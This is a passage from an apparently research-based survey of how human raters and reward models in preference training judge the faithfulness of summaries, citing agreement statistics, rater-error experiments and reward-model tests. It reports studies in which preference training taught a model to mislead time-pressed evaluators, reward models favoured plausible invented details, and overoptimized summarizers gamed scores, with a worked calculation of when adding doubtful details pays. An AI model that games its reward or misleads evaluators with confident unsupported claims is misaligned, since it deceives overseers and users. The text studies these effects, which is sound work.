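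All three projects used agreement as their main measure of label quality. The raw figures are hard to compare because two people choosing at random agree 25 percent of the time when picking the best of four summaries and 50 percent of the time when picking the better of two. The last column gives agreement above chance as a share of the maximum possible, (agreement − chance) / (100 − chance).

| Project and pair | Agreement | Chance | Share above chance |
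|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, two raters | 46% | 25% | 28% |
| 2019, author and rater | 38% | 25% | 17% |
| 2019, two authors | 61% | 25% | 48% |
| 2020, rater and researcher | 77% | 50% | 54% |
| 2020, two researchers | 73% | 50% | 46% |
| 2022, two training raters | 72.6% | about 50% | 45% |
| 2022, two raters from outside the training team | 77.3% | about 50% | 55% |

The 2019 figures are for Reddit summaries and come from a table in the appendix. The main text gives 46 percent for authors and raters, probably because someone read the row for two raters by mistake. The text's figure for another task, choosing the most cheerful continuation of a story, also matches that row.

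If the table is right, raters agreed with each other more than with the authors on summaries, but less on cheerful continuations (38 percent between raters, 44 percent between author and rater). The margins of error are up to 5 points, so this is only suggestive. The result on summaries could arise if raters shared a rule that the authors did not use, and OpenAI suspected that raters were choosing summaries that copied from the source text.

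Agreement between raters and researchers was much higher in the 2020 project. The 77 percent agreement figure covers summaries by a single supervised model and excludes comparisons where either person had no preference. Across the whole project, agreement ranged from about 65 percent for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85 percent for the best raters on the easiest. The estimated average for the training data was 73 percent. Taking the majority choice of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent, but the researchers usually collected one label per comparison to cover more summaries. When researchers discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95 percent. Some of their earlier disagreements may have arisen because one of them had missed details, although people can also persuade each other when they discuss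 a choice.

None of these figures shows whether raters caught unsupported statements. Suppose one summary is fuller but has an invented detail, and the other is thinner but faithful. Two raters who both miss the detail, or both notice it and consider it unimportant, will agree on the fuller summary. When both summaries are faithful, or both contain errors of similar size, agreement depends on other qualities.

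The agreement rate can also be high even if raters never notice unsupported details. If such a detail should decide one comparison in ten, and researchers always notice it but raters never do, the two groups might agree on half of those comparisons and 80 percent of the others. The overall rate would then be 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 50 = 77 percent, the same as the 2020 figure. The real raters surely caught some errors, but the agreement rate cannot show how many.

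In the InstructGPT project, the outside raters were not screened, yet they agreed with each other more often than the screened raters did. These agreement rates cover all kinds of requests, and raters could declare ties, so the rates are even weaker evidence about summaries.

Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, examined four test sets in which each summary is labeled only as faithful or unfaithful. They had five language models judge every sentence separately, then compared two ways of combining the verdicts. Taking the lowest verdict fails the whole summary if one sentence is unsupported, while taking the average gives credit for the sentences that are right. On two of the test sets, the labels correlated more closely with the average for all five models. On the other two, they did so for three of the five.

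Model errors could produce this pattern, because one false alarm changes the lowest verdict much more than it changes the average. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked 492 sentences by hand and found the models' error rates low enough for their test to hold. They also found that in 2 to 40 percent of the summaries labeled faithful, depending on the test set, all five models had objected to at least one sentence, whether or not it was the same one. A human reviewer checked 78 sentences that all five had flagged, sampled from the four test sets, and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful.

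HaluEval, one of the two clearest cases, is weak evidence about people, because *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lists ChatGPT as its annotator. The other case is AggreFact-Other, the mixed collection with the 40 percent figure, where the reviewer confirmed 22 of the 28 flagged sentences. At least on that collection, labelers seem to have approved many summaries because most of the content was right. Raters choosing between two summaries have even more reason to go by a general impression, since they have to weigh other qualities besides faithfulness.

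### Describing the error instead of choosing

Ziegler and colleagues found it hard to choose consistently between four summaries that each had some fault, even when they were sure about the individual faults. In 2019 they proposed that raters instead describe what is wrong with a summary or suggest a correction. Two people who disagree about which problem is worst may still agree that both problems are real.

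A summary of a news item about a warehouse fire in Leeds might add the word "electrical", which the item doesn't support, and leave out Thursday's investigation. One rater might object to the invented cause and another to the omission. If they only had to choose between this summary and another, they might disagree, and their choices wouldn't show why. Written objections would show, for example, that one rater penalized an unsupported statement. Both objections would be correct, and a third person could check each against the news item in seconds. However, a reward model trained on choices can't use written objections directly, so researchers would need a way to turn them into scores. Stiennon and colleagues used comparisons and left explanations and corrections to future work.

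Some recent guidelines for judging faithfulness come close to the 2019 proposal. Ding and colleagues had two graduate students who had published research on trustworthy AI label 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries. For each sentence, the annotator first decides whether it states a fact, then whether the document supports it. If the document doesn't, the annotator looks for outside evidence. A sentence that follows from the document plus outside knowledge gets a separate label, and the annotator must cite a reliable web page. For a sentence labeled unfaithful, the annotator must give evidence from the document and explain the reasoning.

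The separate class covers cases that the OpenAI instructions left to each rater's judgment. For example, one article says the golfer Jack Nicklaus was the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963, and a summary says he won the Masters Tournament. A golf fan would call this supported, because the winner receives a green jacket, while someone else might call it invented. On average, about 9 percent of model-written sentences fell into this class.

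Ding and colleagues also built checks into the annotation process. Annotators had to pass a quiz on difficult cases before starting. Finding relevant passages took the most time, so the software highlighted likely ones for the selected sentence. It also rejected any label that was inconsistent with the annotator's answers to the intermediate questions. A second annotator reviewed every label. For most classes, five language models then checked the labels again, and any disagreements went back to the annotators. Using such a slow process for tens of thousands of comparisons would be very expensive.

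*Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) describes a lighter procedure for summaries of meetings. Annotators see one fact at a time, answer yes or no, and write a one-line reason, which helps to explain disagreements later. On faithfulness, the two annotators reached 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, over 213 items. The figures for the 2020 comparisons are around 0.5. A single fact is much easier to judge than two whole summaries, which explains much of the difference. Agreement about a particular statement is also better evidence about errors than agreement about an overall impression, although both annotators can still be wrong.

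Raters can also score accuracy separately from other qualities, instead of giving only a general preference. In a European Broadcasting Union study of AI assistants (EBU, 2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters evaluated more than 3,000 answers about the news on criteria including accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, and context. These criteria suit news answers better than summaries of a given text, because an answer can score well on context by adding background. Under the 2020 rubric, adding background that isn't in the source would lower a summary's accuracy score.

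## What raters notice, miss and trade away

Suppose a rater prefers a summary that calls a warehouse fire "electrical", although the news item gives no cause. The rater may have overlooked the word. They may have noticed it but still preferred the summary, perhaps because only that one mentioned the investigation. Or they may have used a shortcut, such as picking the summary that sounded better informed, without checking it closely against the item.

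Raters may choose a summary with errors because they overlook the errors, trade accuracy for something else, or rely on shortcuts such as tone. The recorded choice is the same in each case, but experiments can distinguish them. Pointing out an error should change the verdict of raters who overlooked it, but not of those who were trading accuracy for something else. If raters use shortcuts, their verdicts should stay much the same when researchers remove the source, but shift when only the summary's tone changes. Raters who use shortcuts also overlook errors, but in a predictable pattern. For example, they might miss more errors in confident text than in hesitant text, and a model trained on their choices can learn to exploit this.

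### Raters do punish invention

The best evidence that raters penalize unsupported statements comes from CNN/Daily Mail, where raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 for overall quality. Lead-3, which only copies an article's first three sentences, averaged 6.23, while the reference summaries averaged 5.54. Length explained part of the gap, because lead-3 was about 50 percent longer and longer summaries tend to cover more. But Stiennon and colleagues estimated that lead-3 would still score slightly higher, at 5.68, if it were the same length as the references.

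To check whether the raters were wrong, the researchers reviewed 143 of these judgments. Lead-3 scored at least 3 points higher than the reference in 20 of them, while the reference scored higher by a similar margin in only 7. Those 20 cases lowered the references' relative score by about 0.5 points, which is most of the gap. The researchers found the raters' explanations for these cases sensible. Thirteen of the 20 references left out a key point, often because the outlets wrote their bullet points for people who had already seen the headline, which the dataset doesn't include. Ten contained information that was not in the article.

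Journalists had written these additions, so many were probably true, but the raters had only the article and treated them as made up. The raters were therefore judging faithfulness to the article rather than factuality, and they sometimes penalized the additions heavily.

The audit is limited evidence because the researchers looked for faults in references that had lost badly and don't report how many of the other 123 references also contained new information. If half of them did, new information would be no more common in the references that lost badly than in the rest. Also, 13 of the 20 audited references left out a key point, so at most 7 can have lost because of added information alone.

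The conditions also made it easy for raters to penalize invented details. Raters scored accuracy separately, and the competing summary consisted of copied sentences, so it could not contain an invented detail. In the comparisons used for training, raters did not score accuracy separately, and both summaries could contain errors.

### Trading accuracy for coverage

Stiennon and colleagues include one comparison to show how accuracy and coverage can conflict. A woman planning her wedding writes on Reddit that she is anxious about shopping for a dress. Her mother left when she was 14, and she worries that trying on dresses will make her cry and that her future mother-in-law, who is coming along, will take offense. She also describes trouble getting her bridal party together.

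In one summary, a bride-to-be has doubts about trying on wedding dresses and about her bridal party's ability to get things done. The other covers only her belief that she will cry and offend her mother-in-law. The researchers consider the first summary inaccurate, because she never says she has doubts about trying on dresses, and the second accurate but too narrow. Four of the seven raters chose the first.

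The researchers picked this case from ten contested comparisons because it illustrates the conflict, so it can't show how often such conflicts occur. A vote of four to three could easily have gone the other way. We also can't tell from the votes whether the four raters noticed the inaccuracy. Some may have thought "anxious about trying on dresses" meant much the same as "having doubts about trying them on", in which case they saw no error and made no trade-off. A strict reader could also object to the second summary, because it turns the woman's worry into a prediction.

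Models that raters scored higher on coverage also tended to get higher overall scores, on both Reddit posts and news articles. Longer summaries tended to score higher too. Among the larger preference-trained model's news summaries, an extra 100 characters was associated with an overall score 0.87 points higher.

Rewarding coverage is reasonable, because a summary that omits the main point is bad. It becomes a problem when a model can cover more only by including doubtful claims. The correlation between coverage and overall scores across models doesn't show that raters accept doubtful claims in exchange for coverage, since models with better coverage may also be more accurate. Researchers have to compare overall scores with separate records of errors to find out how much an error lowers a summary's score.

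*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) compares crowdworkers' overall scores with separate error checks on 900 texts. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were human-written references. One group of crowdworkers scored the texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Another group checked the same texts for ten types of error, answering yes or no for each.

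Two of the ten questions concern accuracy. For "inconsistency", workers judged whether a text misrepresents or changes information from the request, which in a summarization task includes the article. For factuality, they judged whether the text is false, regardless of what the request said, and could search the web to check. Neither question clearly covers a summary that adds a true detail not found in the article.

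The researchers then fitted a Lasso regression, a method that predicts the overall score from the error marks and drops predictors that contribute little. It kept six types of error, each with a weight that estimates how many points that error takes off the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less.

The averages for individual models show the same weak relationship between overall score and consistency. Falcon 40B received the highest overall score, 3.79, although workers found inconsistencies in 8.1 percent of its texts. MPT 30B scored 3.76, with inconsistencies in 3.1 percent.

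These low weights are consistent with people trading accuracy for other qualities, but they don't prove it. The weights would also be low if the people who gave the overall scores had overlooked most of the errors. Missed errors by the people who marked them would lower the weights too, because faulty texts would have entered the regression as faultless.

### Errors that raters overlook

A second experiment by Hosking and colleagues suggests that workers missed many errors. The researchers collected 1,500 new texts and carefully annotated 300 themselves. Among texts that models wrote without special instructions about tone, workers marked 5.0 percent as inconsistent and the researchers marked 15.2 percent. For factual errors, the figures were 4.3 and 20.3 percent. If all the workers' marks were correct and the researchers' sample was typical, the workers caught about a third of the inconsistencies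 and a fifth of the factual errors.

Individual workers probably did somewhat better than this. The researchers combined several workers' answers by taking the most common one, so an error that only one of four people noticed counted as absent. The researchers also knew what they were looking for and may have been stricter than most readers. Still, the gap is large, even though the researchers explicitly asked the workers about errors. People who only give an overall score have less reason to look for them.

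Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, ran a more direct test by showing raters possible errors and seeing whether their judgments changed. They trained a language model to summarize one aspect of a passage, such as its setting or what it says about a particular person, and to write short criticisms of these summaries. They then asked raters to list as many flaws as they could find in a summary. Half of the raters worked alone, and the other half saw up to eight of the model's criticisms, which they could accept, edit or ignore.

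The passages were 2,048 to 3,840 tokens long. Each question had three summaries: one by the model, one by a person doing the task honestly, and one by the same person with a deliberate flaw meant to be serious but hard to spot. Six different raters worked on each question, so nobody saw the same passage twice. The raters had no time limit, and the researchers told them to take long enough to find every possible criticism at least 90 percent of the time.

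| | Without model criticisms | With model criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Model summaries in which raters found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average score of model summaries (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms judged valid | 73% | 71% |

Raters with help from a model found about 50 percent more flaws overall. To check whether raters had simply accepted the model's suggestions, the people who wrote the misleading summaries judged whether each criticism was valid. The valid share hardly fell, so most of the extra criticisms were real.

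The 0.7-point drop in the average score of the model's summaries suggests that raters had overlooked flaws they cared about. If they had already seen these flaws and decided that they didn't matter, the model's criticisms should have made little difference. Part of the drop could come from reading a list of complaints, which might make any summary look worse. Most of the additional criticisms concerned missing information, and criticisms of accuracy increased only modestly, so the experiment is better evidence of raters overlooking omissions than of them overlooking invented information.

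Raters with unlimited time and instructions to search for flaws missed nearly three quarters of the planted ones, and more than half even with the model's help. These rates are striking, although raters would probably miss a smaller share of ordinary errors, because the writers tried to hide the planted flaws.

Help with finding flaws did less for comparisons, the judgments preference training mostly uses. Saunders and colleagues first tried their method on raters choosing between summaries, and treated the combined choices of five unassisted people as the correct answer. Criticisms written by people made individual raters significantly more accurate, but those written by the model produced only small gains, within the margin of error. One possible reason is that a newly discovered flaw often doesn't change which summary is better. Another is that five unassisted people may all miss the same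 error, and a rater who spots it is then marked wrong.

Time pressure makes checking harder still. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens, which would take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The model chose between two possible answers and argued for its choice. In two experiments, people approved 41 to 47 percent of the wrong answers before the model's preference training and 65 to 70 percent afterwards, although the model had hardly become more accurate. In a third experiment, people had ten minutes to judge programs, and their approval of wrong ones rose from 30 to 48 percent. Wen and colleagues concluded that ordinary preference training can teach a model to mislead the people who evaluate it.

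Critics who examined the code argue that bugs explain much of this result. In the question-answering experiments, the reward model never saw the passage, so it could not reward answers for being correct. The model being trained saw only the beginning of the passage, which almost nine times out of ten did not contain enough information to answer the question, so it could do little except guess and argue persuasively. The critics reran one of the experiments with the full passage, a newer model and different prompts, and accuracy rose to about 70 percent during training. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two experiments.

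Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately used flawed reward models to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They also noted that training software commonly cuts off long inputs. That is a good reason to study weak supervision, but a reward model that never sees the passage is much more handicapped than a person who has three minutes to read it. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about what ordinary preference training does to a model. The criticism does not affect the approval rates before training, which show how badly people check long texts in a hurry. Stiennon and colleagues' raters presumably missed less, because most Reddit posts are far shorter and the raters faced only a minimum speed requirement.

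### Judging by tone and first impressions

Hosking and colleagues found that the errors people miss depend on how a text sounds. This is a bigger problem for training than if raters missed errors at random, because a model could predict which errors they would miss. Before each request, the researchers gave the model a hidden instruction to write cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. Two other instructions asked for simple or complex language. The table gives the percentage of texts, excluding refusals, in which crowdworkers and the researchers found each type of error.

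| Instruction | Inconsistency: workers | Inconsistency: researchers | Factual errors: workers | Factual errors: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 15.2 | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Cautious | 8.5 | 14.6 | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| Assertive | 2.6 | 19.3 | 2.2 | 24.6 |
| Simple language | 4.1 | 16.7 | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| Complex language | 2.4 | 10.2 | 4.4 | 18.6 |

Workers reported the most factual errors in the cautious texts, where the researchers found the fewest. They reported less than a third as many in the assertive texts, although the researchers found about twice as many there as in the cautious ones. By the same rough calculation as before, workers caught 58 percent of the inconsistencies in cautious texts and 13 percent in assertive ones. The 58 percent may be too high, because a hesitant tone could also have led workers to mark errors that were not there.

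The researchers' percentages are based on 60 texts or fewer per instruction, so differences of a few points between rows mean little. The gap between workers and researchers on the assertive texts is much too large to come from the small samples. The experiment also mixes summaries with product descriptions and how-to instructions, which leave more room for a persuasive tone than a short summary does, so the effect on summaries alone may be smaller.

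More assertive texts also received higher overall scores (correlation 0.68). The researchers could not determine whether assertiveness raised the scores or better texts seemed more assertive. At the same level of quality, Llama 2 13B, which was trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than the other models. Preference training that rewards a confident tone could explain this, but the models differ in many other ways, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

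Another part of the study suggests that people form a general impression of a text first and let it influence their search for errors. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed workers a text the model had written for a different request. Such a text is off topic but no more likely to be false than any other. Workers rated it lower than the text beside it more than 97 percent of the time, so they were paying attention. But they also marked more factual errors and internal contradictions in these texts. The same habit would favor a fluent, complete summary with one invented detail.

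Looking for errors before giving an overall score may reduce this effect. In the first experiment, the overall scores of workers who had first checked for errors were more closely related to nearly every type of error than the scores of workers who gave only an overall score. Falcon 40B averaged 3.79 among people who gave only an overall score and 3.66 among those who had just checked for errors, while MPT 30B stayed almost the same (3.76 and 3.77) and so moved ahead of Falcon. Hosking and colleagues attribute the closer relationship to priming, meaning that the questions made people think about errors. Some of it may arise because the same person marked the errors and gave the score, so both reflect the same impressions and mistakes. That would not so easily explain the change in the models' averages, though the change is small.

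Another test for shortcuts is whether people need the source to rate a summary. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022), annotators rated 12 systems' summaries of 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles. Under one set of instructions, they rated how much they liked a summary without seeing the article, and under another, they had the article and rated how well the summary covered its important information. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.926, so having the article barely changed the result.

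Raters agreed with each other more when they had not seen the article (0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) than when they had (0.22). High agreement may come partly from shared preferences about style or length, which raters can apply without reading the article.

This result does not prove that annotators ignored the article. A long, specific summary looks comprehensive and often is, so careful and superficial readers could give similar ratings. More importantly, annotators were asked to rate coverage. An invented detail doesn't change whether a summary includes the important information, so even a perfectly careful annotator had no reason to penalize it. The experiment shows how easily annotators can rely on an impression instead of checking coverage, but a study of accuracy would need a different question. Raters may also use copying as a shortcut, because they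 can easily recognize sentences from the source.

### When adding a doubtful detail pays

A small model shows how these causes combine. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate of what happened in any of the projects. Suppose a summarizer can add a detail that raises the summary's score by c. With probability p, the detail is false, in the sense that the source does not support it. If it is false, raters catch it with probability q, and a caught error costs b. The average effect of adding the detail is then

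c − pqb,

so adding it pays when c > pqb, or equivalently when p < c/(qb).

Suppose c is 0.3 and b is 2 on a 7-point scale. If raters catch every error, adding the detail raises the expected rating as long as it has less than a 15 percent chance of being false. If they catch half, the limit rises to 30 percent. These values of c and b are at least plausible. In the news summaries mentioned above, an extra 35 characters was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, and under the 2020 rubric even a small unsupported statement lowered the accuracy score by 2 points.

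One can also calculate the limit for the detection rates in the experiments, although those rates come from different tasks and the planted flaws were unusually hard to find.

| Share of errors caught (q) | Source of the figure | Adding the detail pays if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | Perfect raters | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | Invented | 0.30 |
| 0.45 | Planted flaws, raters with model criticisms | 0.33 |
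| 0.27 | Planted flaws, raters without help | 0.56 |
| 0.13 | Inconsistencies in assertive texts | Any value |

Raters lower q when they overlook errors, and c is large compared with b when they trade accuracy for coverage. Either one alone can make it worthwhile for a model to risk errors. For example, a detail that adds 0.8 points is worth including at up to a 40 percent risk of error, even if raters catch every error. When raters use shortcuts, q also depends on the wording, so a model can improve its score by stating a doubtful detail more confidently.

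In the model, adding a made-up detail raises the average score only if raters catch fewer than 15 percent of such errors, because the detail is almost certain to lack support (p is close to 1). If raters catch half of all errors, adding an inference with a 25 percent chance of being wrong still raises the score, while adding a made-up detail lowers it by 0.7 points. Imperfect raters should therefore discourage outright invention but still encourage plausible overstatements, such as turning anxiety about trying on dresses into doubts about trying them on.

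Because q and b appear only as a product, better detection and harsher penalties have the same effect on average. Raising q from 0.27 to 0.45, as the model's criticisms did for planted flaws, lowers the limit from 56 to 33 percent. Instructions that raised the penalty from 2 points to about 3.3 would lower it by the same amount, even if raters found no additional errors.

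## What the reward model learned about accuracy

Raters take no part in the reinforcement learning itself, so their objections to unsupported statements affect it only if the reward model has learned to score such statements lower. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. On pairs of summaries by the 6.7B supervised model, the larger reward model agreed with a rater 69.7 percent of the time, about as often as two raters agreed with each other (70.8 percent). Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. These figures measure only agreement with raters, including raters who overlooked an error.

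### Tests with altered summaries

To find out what the scores depended on, the researchers built pairs in which one summary was meant to be better. They recorded how often each reward model gave that summary the higher score, in percent:

| Better summary | Worse summary | 1.3B | 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The same with people's roles reversed | 92.9 | 97.2 |
| Summary that a person had edited to improve it | The same before the edit | 79.4 | 82.8 |
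| Reference summary of a post that asks for no advice | The same plus "What should I do?" | 34.3 | 74.5 |
| Title of the post | The title repeated twice | 84.6 | 58.4 |
| Title of the post | Title of another post in the same forum | 98.8 | 97.2 |
| First three sentences of the post | The same sentences shuffled | 68.1 | 75.5 |
| Reference summary | First three sentences of the post | 63.0 | 56.4 |
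| Reference summary | Three random sentences from the post | 69.5 | 59.5 |

The figures for reversed roles and edits come from the paper's main text. The appendix gives slightly higher figures without explanation: 93.1 and 97.4 percent for reversed roles, and 81.2 and 83.7 percent for edits. The difference is too small to matter here.

Reversing the roles in a summary tests whether a reward model penalizes contradictions of the post. "I forgot to give my boss my schedule" might become "My boss forgot to give me her schedule", which has almost the same words and length but says the wrong person forgot. Both reward models nearly always scored the original higher, so what a summary claimed did affect its score. Some reversals sound odd even to someone who hasn't read the post ("my dog took me to the vet"), so a model could score those lower without comparing them to the post. The test was also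 easy because the reversed summary covered no more of the post than the original did, so it had no extra coverage to offset the error.

The test that added "What should I do?" to summaries comes closest to plausible invention. It used posts from r/tifu, a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. Requests for advice are common elsewhere in the dataset, so the question sounds natural but has no basis in the post. The 1.3B model scored the version with the question higher about two thirds of the time. A model would behave like this if it had learned what good summaries usually contain but didn't compare them with the post. The 6.7B model did much better but still preferred the version with the question in a quarter of cases, even though the added sentence was always the same.

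The added question also makes the summary longer, so a preference for length could explain the result. That can't be the whole explanation for the 1.3B model, which scored a title repeated twice lower than the single title 84.6 percent of the time. The 6.7B model did so only 58.4 percent of the time, so the larger model was not better on every test.

The human edits mix many kinds of improvement. Editors made the smallest changes that would improve a summary, and other people preferred the edited version 84.1 percent of the time without knowing which one it was. The 6.7B model's rate was within about a percentage point of that. In one printed example, the editor changed "a girl told me she loved me" to "liked me", and the score rose by 0.82, which corresponds to a predicted 69 percent chance that a rater would prefer the corrected version. In another, someone's friend smashed their phone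 after seeing a picture of a tarantula. The editor replaced the loss of "a good friend" with the loss of a phone, and the score fell by 0.64. The correction suggests that the lost friendship was a plausible embellishment, which the reward model favored. The researchers drew these examples at random from small edits that had changed the score by more than 0.5, so the examples don't show how common either result is.

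Stiennon and colleagues did not report a test in which they inserted a false name, date or cause into an otherwise faithful summary. They also didn't compare a more detailed summary containing an invented detail with a less detailed but faithful one, although raters and reward models often have to make this comparison in practice. The evidence that the reward models penalized contradictions is fairly strong, but the evidence on plausible inventions comes mostly from a single stock sentence.

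### How a preference for length rewards unsupported detail

The reward models were worse at recognizing an improvement when it made the summary shorter. The 6.7B model scored edits that shortened the summary above the original only 62.6 percent of the time, compared with 76.4 percent for people (the appendix gives 66.0 and 76.2 percent). For edits that made the summary longer, the appendix gives 89.2 percent for the model and 88.6 percent for people.

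The averages in the appendix imply that about 76 percent of all the edits added length. A rule that always chose the longer version would have been right that often, not far below the reward model's 84 percent. The edits that shortened the summary are more informative, because that rule would get all of them wrong. The reward model got about two thirds of them right, so length clearly affected its scores but did not fully determine them.

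This matters for faithfulness because the simplest way to correct an unsupported statement is to delete it. If a news item about a warehouse fire gives no cause, an editor should remove the sentence "An electrical fault started the fire" from its summary, which makes the summary more accurate but shorter. The paper doesn't classify the shortening edits by purpose, and many of them probably removed repetition or unimportant points, so it is unclear how often the reward model missed a correction of this kind.

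Part of the preference for length came from the raters. They chose the longer of two summaries by the 6.7B supervised model 56.9 percent of the time, and the reward model scored the longer one higher 60.3 percent of the time. On news articles, the figures were 62.4 and 64.7 percent. The reward model agreed with raters on 66.5 percent of the news pairs, only about 4 percentage points more than if it had always picked the longer summary.

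A preference for length changes the earlier calculation of when a doubtful detail raises the score, because even a useless sentence now raises it. If an extra sentence adds 0.3 regardless of content, and the reward model subtracts 0.5 for each unsupported statement it detects but detects only half of them, an invented sentence raises the score by 0.05 on average. Without the preference for length, it would lower the score by 0.25 on average.

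A summarizer can also write longer summaries and stay faithful to the source, by copying more of it or including its minor points. A preference for length rewards every way of adding length, and the other parts of the score determine which one the summarizer learns. The trained models learned to write summaries close to the 48-token limit. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that if the models' summaries had been as long as the references, raters would have chosen them about 5 percentage points less often, which for the 6.7B model is still about 65 percent of the time.

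### Which comparisons teach accuracy

What a reward model learns also depends on which comparisons it is trained on. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) took comparisons from the 2020 dataset that more than one rater had judged and made four training sets of 2,000 each. One had the highest agreement between raters, one had the lowest, one had a range of agreement levels, and one was a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set.

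They then compared the scores with experts' ratings of the news summaries in SummEval. "Consistency" there means a summary's facts match its source, and "relevance" means it selects the important content. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 would mean the reward model and the experts ranked everything in the same order.

| Training comparisons | Consistency | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
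| High agreement | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Random | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Range of agreement | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Low agreement | 0.29 | −0.13 | 0.09 |

The reward model trained on a range of agreement levels best predicted raters' choices on new comparisons, but its scores correlated with consistency less than half as strongly as those of the model trained on high-agreement comparisons. Choosing a reward model by how well it predicts preferences could therefore mean choosing one less sensitive to factual errors. Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward models with several random seeds and kept the one that did best on held-out comparisons, a sensible procedure that does not specifically select for accuracy.

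Raters tend to agree when one summary is clearly worse, for example because it contains a serious factual error. They are more likely to disagree when choosing between a fuller summary with a doubtful detail and a sparser, faithful one. This would explain why the reward model learned more about consistency from high-agreement comparisons, although Gooding and Mansoor did not sort the comparisons by type of error.

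The result needs replication. Gooding and Mansoor note that their random sample had nearly the same spread of agreement as the set designed to have a range, but the models trained on the two sets differed widely on consistency (0.69 and 0.35). Chance differences between small training sets may explain much of the gap. Gooding and Mansoor also trained summarizers with the four reward models, but evaluated the summaries only with ROUGE, which can miss unsupported statements.

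### What happens when the score rises too far

Reinforcement learning also changes the summaries that the reward model has to judge. In the lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An overoptimized summarizer earns high scores on new posts too, but the scores no longer match what people want.

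Stiennon and colleagues showed this with an earlier version of their 1.3B reward model. They trained several summarizers against it, each with a different KL penalty, and asked raters to compare the results with the reference summaries. They measured how far each summarizer had moved from the supervised model by the KL divergence, which is the average of the log ratio in the KL penalty. Weakening the penalty by lowering β from 0.10 to 0.05 raised the divergence from 3.8 to 19.

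Raters liked the summaries more after a little optimization. With further optimization, the reward model kept predicting improvement while raters' preference for the summaries fell. Eventually, the summaries that the reward model scored higher were worse.

The paper includes examples from a summarizer with a divergence of 250. In a summary of at most 48 tokens, a typical token was therefore at least 180 times as probable under the trained model as under the supervised one. The summaries are full of misspellings and insults, and nearly all end with a plea such as "pls halp". They still give a rough idea of the post, but they repeat the same claims about different people. In one reference summary, a landlord hasn't repaired a fridge after numerous discussions. The overoptimized summary of the same post has the landlord "stubbornly" delaying the repair despite a "tried reasonable compromise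 offer". Six of the first eight examples mention an attempted compromise, in disputes with a landlord, a roommate and an employee, among others, but none of the reference summaries for these posts does.

In another example, the reference summary describes a girlfriend as secretive on social networks, while the overoptimized summary describes her as snooping. This looks like a role reversal, the kind of error the later reward models almost always caught in the tests.

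The paper doesn't print the posts, so they may support some of these claims. But it is unlikely that so many people described a failed compromise. These claims, and the pleas for help, are typical of a dataset dominated by relationship problems. The reward model seems to have rewarded such statements whether or not the post supported them, much as the final 1.3B model usually favored the added "What should I do?"

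The summarizers that Stiennon and colleagues used for their main results had much lower divergences, 18 for the 1.3B model and 14 for the 6.7B model. The extreme examples therefore show which features the earlier reward model scored highly when the summarizer was almost unconstrained, not what those models' summaries were like.

Researchers have also studied overoptimization without human raters. Lambert describes experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), who used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimized language models against those. The smaller model's score kept rising while the 6-billion-parameter model's score peaked and fell. The decline came later and was gentler when the reward models trained on those choices were larger. That fits the better results of the 6.7B model on some of the 2020 tests,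 but a larger reward model is still trained on the same choices, including those in which raters overlooked an invented detail.

### Choosing the best of many summaries

A milder way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling. The supervised model writes N summaries of a post, the reward model scores them, and the program keeps the one with the highest score. The summarizer itself needs no further training. Its divergence from the supervised model follows from N alone:

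KL = log N − (N−1)/N, with natural logarithms.

To see why, rank all the summaries that the supervised model might write by their scores, and let u be the share of its output that scores below a given summary. For one random summary, u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. For the best of N, the probability density of u is N·u^(N−1), which is also how much more likely best-of-N sampling is to produce that summary than a single draw is. The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over best-of-N summaries:

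log N + (N−1) × (average of log u).

The average of log u is −1/N, which gives the formula log N − (N − 1)/N for the divergence. For N = 64, this is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2. The derivation assumes that no two summaries tie, but a language model can write the same summary twice, so *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) treats the formula as an upper bound.

The divergence grows slowly with N. Even 2,048 samples, the most that Stiennon and colleagues tried, give only 6.6. Reaching the 6.7B summarizer's 14 would take about 3.3 million samples per post. Although reinforcement learning moved further from the supervised model, raters found its summaries similar in quality to best-of-N summaries at the same average reward. Optimizing for the reward model worked better than optimizing for ROUGE, where quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level.

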